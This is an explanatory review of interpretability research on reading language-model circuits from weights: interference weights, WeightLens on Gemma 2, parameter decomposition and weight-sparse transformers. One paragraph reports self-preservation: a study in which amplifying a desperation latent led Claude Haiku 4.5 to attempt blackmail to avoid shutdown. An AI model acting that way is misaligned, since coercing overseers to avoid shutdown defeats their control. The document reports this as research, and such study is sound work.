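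They gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight *w* that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ *w*² E[*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the source's activation and *p* is the probability that the model gives the output token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the model already considers its target very unlikely. For example, a weight has 2,500 times less effect when *p* is 0.0001 than when it is 0.5.

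The second definition from the 2025 note is helpfulness, which is how much removing a weight raises the loss on average. A negative value means the weight does harm. This definition is more decisive than the first but takes much more compute, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding the sign of the average requires a lot of text.

One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

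This is the clearest known example of an interference weight in a trained transformer. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the interference can't be an artifact of a flawed sparse autoencoder or transcoder.

In the same example, the model still gets the right answer because the errors from different paths favor different tokens and so don't reinforce each other. The direct path from the input contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". All three are wrong, but the correct token, "E", gets a fairly high score from every path and has the highest total when the scores are added.

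Large weights are misleading for some latents but not others. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights to the pieces of Chinese characters it should predict, and filtering hardly changed the list of top weights. For a latent that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights were to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

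Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition, which TWERA handles badly. One latent fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but these are misleading because the position signals arriving directly and through attention almost cancel. The activating signal comes from attention to earlier code, and negative weights from other kinds of whitespace stop the latent from firing in the wrong place. Those negative weights were among the most effective. Turner and colleagues detected them by calculating what the latent would have done without each weight, instead of looking only at when it fired.

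Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle range of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so this measure couldn't tell them apart.

### How many connections are left

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a circuit diagram small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error. The full model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than that of uniform guessing. Removing 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 percent is about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count.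 When they cut the number of weights to roughly that parameter count, the model performed much worse.

To see whether a better score would solve the problem, the researchers directly estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled weights. Of these, 47.6 percent helped on average. About half of all weights would have a positive average if their effects were pure noise, so this figure is less informative than it looks. However, tens of percent of the weights had a statistically clear benefit.

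The total benefit was much more concentrated. They estimate that the most helpful 2.43 percent of weights provide 90 percent of it, and the most helpful 13.6 percent provide 99 percent. That 2.43 percent is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count but far more manageable than 50 million. The estimate may be too optimistic because it adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage. Finding those weights would also require calculating the helpfulness of all 331 million.

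In the sample, the total harm from harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from helpful ones. So most of the clutter in this model's weights comes from a huge number of connections that barely matter, many of them slightly useful, rather than from connections that seriously disrupt its predictions.

Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining density to the basis, the set of units between which they measure connections. Suppose any of 500 tokens that end a word can come before any of 1,000 tokens that start one. Describing this token by token takes 500,000 weights, all useful. If the units were "ends a word" and "starts a word", it would take one connection, plus a list of which tokens belong to each group. Scoring the 500,000 weights individually could not reveal this shorter description.

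This is a good reason not to expect much from better scores, because helpfulness already measures each weight's importance directly, but it doesn't show that a better basis exists. Some of the density could also come from the transcoder, since several of its latents respond to unrelated things, as the four attention heads probably do.

The small model also lacks two important features of real language models. It has only one layer, so interference can't build up across layers, which is the main danger according to the theory in the previous section. It also has no normalization, which in most transformers rescales the residual stream before each sublayer. Each virtual weight in the small model is therefore a fixed product of matrices, whereas normalization makes the strength of a connection depend partly on everything else in the residual stream.

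### Whether interference can be ignored

Even if we could separate functional weights from interference perfectly, it's unclear whether we could ignore the interference. Olah and colleagues think ignoring it is probably reasonable for alignment, where the main concern is what the model has learned to do, but they aren't fully convinced and say the idea "warrants serious scrutiny". They also suggest that whether we can ignore interference may determine whether it is possible to understand a whole model from its weights.

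The work on TWERA offers some evidence that filtered weights can show what a latent does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner examined several latents related to desperation in a test where an AI system could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one had filtered connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail when they increased its activation.

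But interference weights affect the output, and someone could exploit them. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a model to make a mistake. One hypothesis is that the change slightly activates many features, whose interference adds up and pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports that Gorton and Lewis found support for this hypothesis in 2025, and that training toy models on adversarial examples reduced their superposition.

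Elimadi repeated this result with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that adversarial training made the network drop features. In one experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the network dropped exactly the weak ones. The setup made this outcome likely because, by the paper's formula, the attack could shift an input by roughly 1, while no weak feature was ever stronger than 0.2. The result shows that a network will drop features that an attack can easily overwhelm, but it doesn't show that interference made those features vulnerable.

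Results from image classifiers are mixed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features such networks represent before and after adversarial training. The number rose, at most doubling, on simple two-class tasks and fell by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. The number should have fallen consistently if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. This is strong evidence against a simple link between the two, but interference could still be one of several routes for an attack. A network could represent more features and still reduce the particular overlaps that an attacker would use.

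Effectiveness and helpfulness could also miss connections that matter for alignment, because both are averages over ordinary training text. A connection scores zero if its source never fires in the sample, however strongly it would act on an unusual prompt. To look for rare behaviour, researchers would need to score the weights on inputs that might trigger it, and they may not know what those inputs are.

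## Reading circuits from the weights of Gemma 2 and other language models

Gemma 2 2B has far more virtual weights than the 331 million in the previous section's tiny transformer. It has 26 layers, and Gemma Scope includes a transcoder with 16,384 latents for the MLP in each one. Every latent can connect directly to every latent in every later layer. With 325 pairs of layers and 16,384² connections per pair, that makes about 87 billion connections, over 30 times the model's 2.6 billion parameters. This count leaves out connections that pass through attention and those to and from the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

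Any one of these connections is easy to calculate as a fixed dot product of two latents' directions. In Gemma, however, normalization and attention also affect how much of the signal gets through. When Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, trace a particular prompt, they therefore put a matrix J in the middle of that product:

influence = (activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · J · the later latent's encoder direction)

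J describes how a small change in the residual stream at the earlier layer affects the residual stream at the later layer, with attention patterns and normalization fixed at their values for that prompt. J depends on the prompt, so without one only the plain product is left.

### Describing latents from their weights

WeightLens, a method from the same paper, uses these plain products to describe a latent by the tokens that activate it. It works through the layers from first to last, with three steps for each latent:

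1. It multiplies the latent's encoder direction by the embedding of every token and keeps the outliers, those more than 4.5 standard deviations above the average. It also multiplies the decoder direction by the output vocabulary to find tokens that the latent promotes.
2. It calculates the connections from all latents in each earlier layer and keeps those more than three standard deviations above the average. The tokens that describe those earlier latents become candidates too.
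3. It runs each candidate token through the model by itself and discards the token if the latent stays inactive.

The third step matters because a cutoff of three standard deviations isn't strict with this many connections. If the connection weights followed a normal distribution, as one token's virtual weights roughly did in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, about 22 of every 16,384 would pass by chance. A latent in layer 20, counting from zero, has 20 earlier layers, so about 440 of its connections would pass by chance.

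For example, one latent in layer 20 fires on the word "all". The tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. These connections look like the useless "utions" weight in the tiny transformer, though their effect on the loss is unknown. The raw weights also show a more sensible connection, from a latent in layer 18 that responds to "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", this latent made the second-largest contribution to the layer 20 latent's activation, 8.03. The largest, 8.91, came from the embedding of "all", which did not stand out in the raw weights.

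The check also rejects some connections that are probably real. For example, a layer 3 latent that fires on Python plotting code has a strong connection from a latent for "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens drops those words because they don't activate the layer 3 latent when they appear alone. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the latent but is unrelated to plotting.

WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 32.7 percent of Gemma's latents, compared with 58.8 percent for GPT-2 small and 25.4 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, the share was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered later. Layer 12 had the lowest share, although only about six of its latents are active on a typical token. Most of the layer's latents respond to very specific contexts. One fires on references to things the text has already mentioned, a pattern that no list of tokens can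 express. GPT-2's share didn't dip in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the cause is rotary position encoding, which Gemma and Llama use to track token positions and GPT-2 doesn't, but the models differ in many other ways.

The team used a language model as a judge to score the descriptions. Clarity is high if text written from the description activates the latent. Responsiveness is high if the latent fires more strongly on natural text that fits the description, and purity is high if it fires on little else. Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent's activation changes the model's output as the description implies. The table shows scores averaged over ten of Gemma's layers. It compares WeightLens with MaxAct*, which describes latents from the text that activates them most, and with the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents.

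| Measure | WeightLens | MaxAct* | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

So the weights alone can often reveal something that activates a latent, but the lower purity suggests that they miss other things that activate it. Descriptions based on text also did poorly on the latents without a validated description. The near-zero faithfulness scores are a bigger problem for anyone looking for circuits, because they mean that knowing what activates a latent reveals little about what the model uses it for. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute these scores to redundancy in the model, which makes changing a single latent ineffective.

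No published study seems to have measured how removing single virtual weights changes Gemma 2's loss. A random sample of several thousand would be enough to estimate what share of the weights help, so their number isn't the main obstacle. But Gemma 2 2B is about 900 times the size of the tiny transformer, so testing the same number of weights on the same amount of text would take very roughly 900 times as much compute.

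### Connections through attention

An attention head copies information from selected earlier tokens. Its QK circuit is the weights that select the tokens, and its OV circuit is the weights that copy the information. In a small, informal study, one researcher calculated both circuits for the heads in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the residual stream before and after that layer. This gave two tables per head, each with about 268 million connections between features.

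The OV connections were easier to interpret. In head 0, a latent for scientific research promotes one for verbs that describe completed actions, which are common in scientific writing. A latent for mathematical constants suppresses one for social equity, which may help separate two meanings of "equal". But the two strongest connections in that table, both from a latent for the word "little", had no obvious explanation. The evidence is weak because these examples come from the top 30 or so of 268 million connections, and many of the automatically written labels were poor. The researcher also left the layer's MLP and the position encoding out of the calculation, and didn't run the model to check the results.

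In head 7, many of the strongest QK connections link a latent to itself, and they often come in groups of four. The table shows one such group.

| | Looking from conditional phrases | Looking from technical parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At conditional phrases | 0.328 | −0.324 |
| At technical parameters | −0.327 | 0.322 |

Each kind of text attends to its own kind and avoids the other. A single direction could produce all four numbers in the table. Suppose the head compares tokens along one direction, on which conditional phrases score 0.57 and technical parameters score −0.57. Multiplying the scores gives 0.325 when the kinds match and −0.325 when they don't, almost exactly as in the table. If the head works this way, it has learned one comparison, and listing its effects on pairs of latents makes it look like four separate rules.

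### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for units of this simpler kind. Instead of listing the connections between latents, it splits a weight matrix into a sum of components:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Component *c* reads the input along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. In the pentagon example from the previous section, one component, which reads along direction 1 and writes along direction A, produced all 25 virtual weights, so we don't need to explain each entry in the table separately.

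There are endless ways to split a matrix, so the method needs rules for choosing one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require the components to be simple and to add up to the original weights, and want as few as possible to be necessary on any one input. They also require that removing any combination of the unnecessary components leaves the output unchanged. Their method, VPD, enforces this during training by searching for the most damaging combinations. Without this search, the errors from removing several components might cancel out and make a bad decomposition look good.

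This gives another way to recognize interference. When only feature 3 is on in the pentagon example, the component for feature 1 still produces an output of −0.81. If that output serves no purpose, the model should work just as well on that input without the component.

The components don't always correspond to separate circuits, though. When a single weight doubles two opposite features, as in the example by Olah, Turner and Conerly, the decomposition will find one component rather than two. This result describes the model accurately but doesn't recover the ideal weights.

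Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The components VPD found were about as interpretable as transcoder latents. VPD also worked on attention layers, where computations are often spread over several heads. The team understood some components well enough to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons.

VPD has been much less successful on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, ASPD, on the output matrix of the layer 13 MLP in Gemma 2 2B. ASPD learns a dictionary of activation latents together with the weight components, and each latent switches one component on or off. It also trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD relies on the output of the whole model, many layers later.

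The table shows the results for Gemma, including a transcoder treated as a kind of parameter decomposition. The intruder score is how often a language model correctly picks the odd one out of five texts, four on which a component was active and one from a different component. Random guessing scores 0.2. Overlap measures how often two components are active on the same tokens. The last column compares removing the components that most affect a chosen latent with removing random ones. A value above 1 means the targeted removal was more selective.

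| Method | Intruder score | Overlap | Selectivity of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

ASPD's components were much easier to interpret, but the transcoder's allowed more selective edits. VPD's scores were no better than chance. Because VPD produced interpretable components in the small model it was designed for, this suggests that its training failed on this matrix. ASPD also has an easier task, because its components only have to reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text. They don't have to add up to the original weights or withstand removal in every combination, so ASPD's better scores don't show that it is more faithful to how Gemma works.

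Showing a circuit takes more than one weight matrix, so Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 in GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They recovered much of a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that keeps the model from repeating "John".

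Cao and colleagues identify connected components with essentially the same score as Anthropic's expected residual attribution (ERA), applied to components instead of latents. So although parameter decomposition can reduce the clutter within a matrix, the connections between matrices still need filtering. The score can also miss inhibition between components, as it can between latents.

Another option is to make the components themselves sparse. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each component reads from and writes to only a few of the model's dimensions. They matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1 percent of the data and applied the method to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but didn't test Gemma.

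### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train models with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could without pushing the loss above a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

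One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. By comparison, a transcoder latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has 327,680 direct connections from earlier latents.

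The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, but at a "terrible cost". Yan and colleagues cite figures from the OpenAI work showing that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Studying sparse models also doesn't explain existing models such as Gemma. Gao and colleagues have started to address this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

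The circuits themselves may also misrepresent how the model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. But the extraction method also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. That circuit needed only about 30 nodes (neurons and similar units) for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with around ten for predicting the correct pronoun.

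In another test, the full model usually chose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori extracted circuits using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. Many of these circuits instead chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right on 81 percent of those same-gender prompts.

These are strong reasons to distrust circuits chosen only for being small and accurate on one task. Drori points out that they count against the extraction method rather than sparse training. Drori also set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages, which may produce more faithful circuits. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire team raises a similar concern, saying that their experience with adversarial removal casts some doubt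 on how faithful the subnetworks found by other methods are.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by testing single weights without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, find the text where the predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. Rules held up for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and 9.6 percent in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training makes single weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short explanation.

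### Using the model's own neurons

Transcoders and decompositions both add learned parts that may not match the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits could be built from ordinary neurons instead. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neuron circuits were as small as those made from SAE latents. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported this conclusion.

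Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's contribution with a more accurate method.

Some transcoder latents are copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counts a latent as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost never this similar. Most of the transcoders in the study had a distinct group of such latents, and in Gemma 3 4B the group appeared about halfway through the model.

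For these latents, at least, the transcoder's weights are close to weights the model has. But this isn't enough to read the whole circuit from the weights. Neurons in different layers still interact through the residual stream, which many features share, and Arora and colleagues selected their neurons by measuring contributions on particular sentences. A neuron that helps with verb agreement may do something else on other text.

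### New tools for Gemma 3

Google DeepMind has since released a larger set of tools for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the two smallest models, it also provides cross-layer transcoders, which can represent a feature spread over several layers as one latent instead of many similar ones.

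Many of the new transcoders have a skip connection, a matrix that handles the linear part of an MLP's behaviour, so the latents only have to model the rest. This should make the latents cleaner, but it also makes the connections between them harder to calculate. A signal from one latent can pass through the skip connections of intermediate layers on its way to another, and the plain product that WeightLens uses would leave out those routes.

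The number of connections has grown too. The widest transcoders available for every layer of Gemma 3 27B have about 262,000 latents each, which gives about 130 trillion direct connections between latents across the model's 62 layers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that people studying circuits may prefer the version with about 16,000 latents per layer, because wider ones take more resources to use. It also says that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hopes others will find the release useful.
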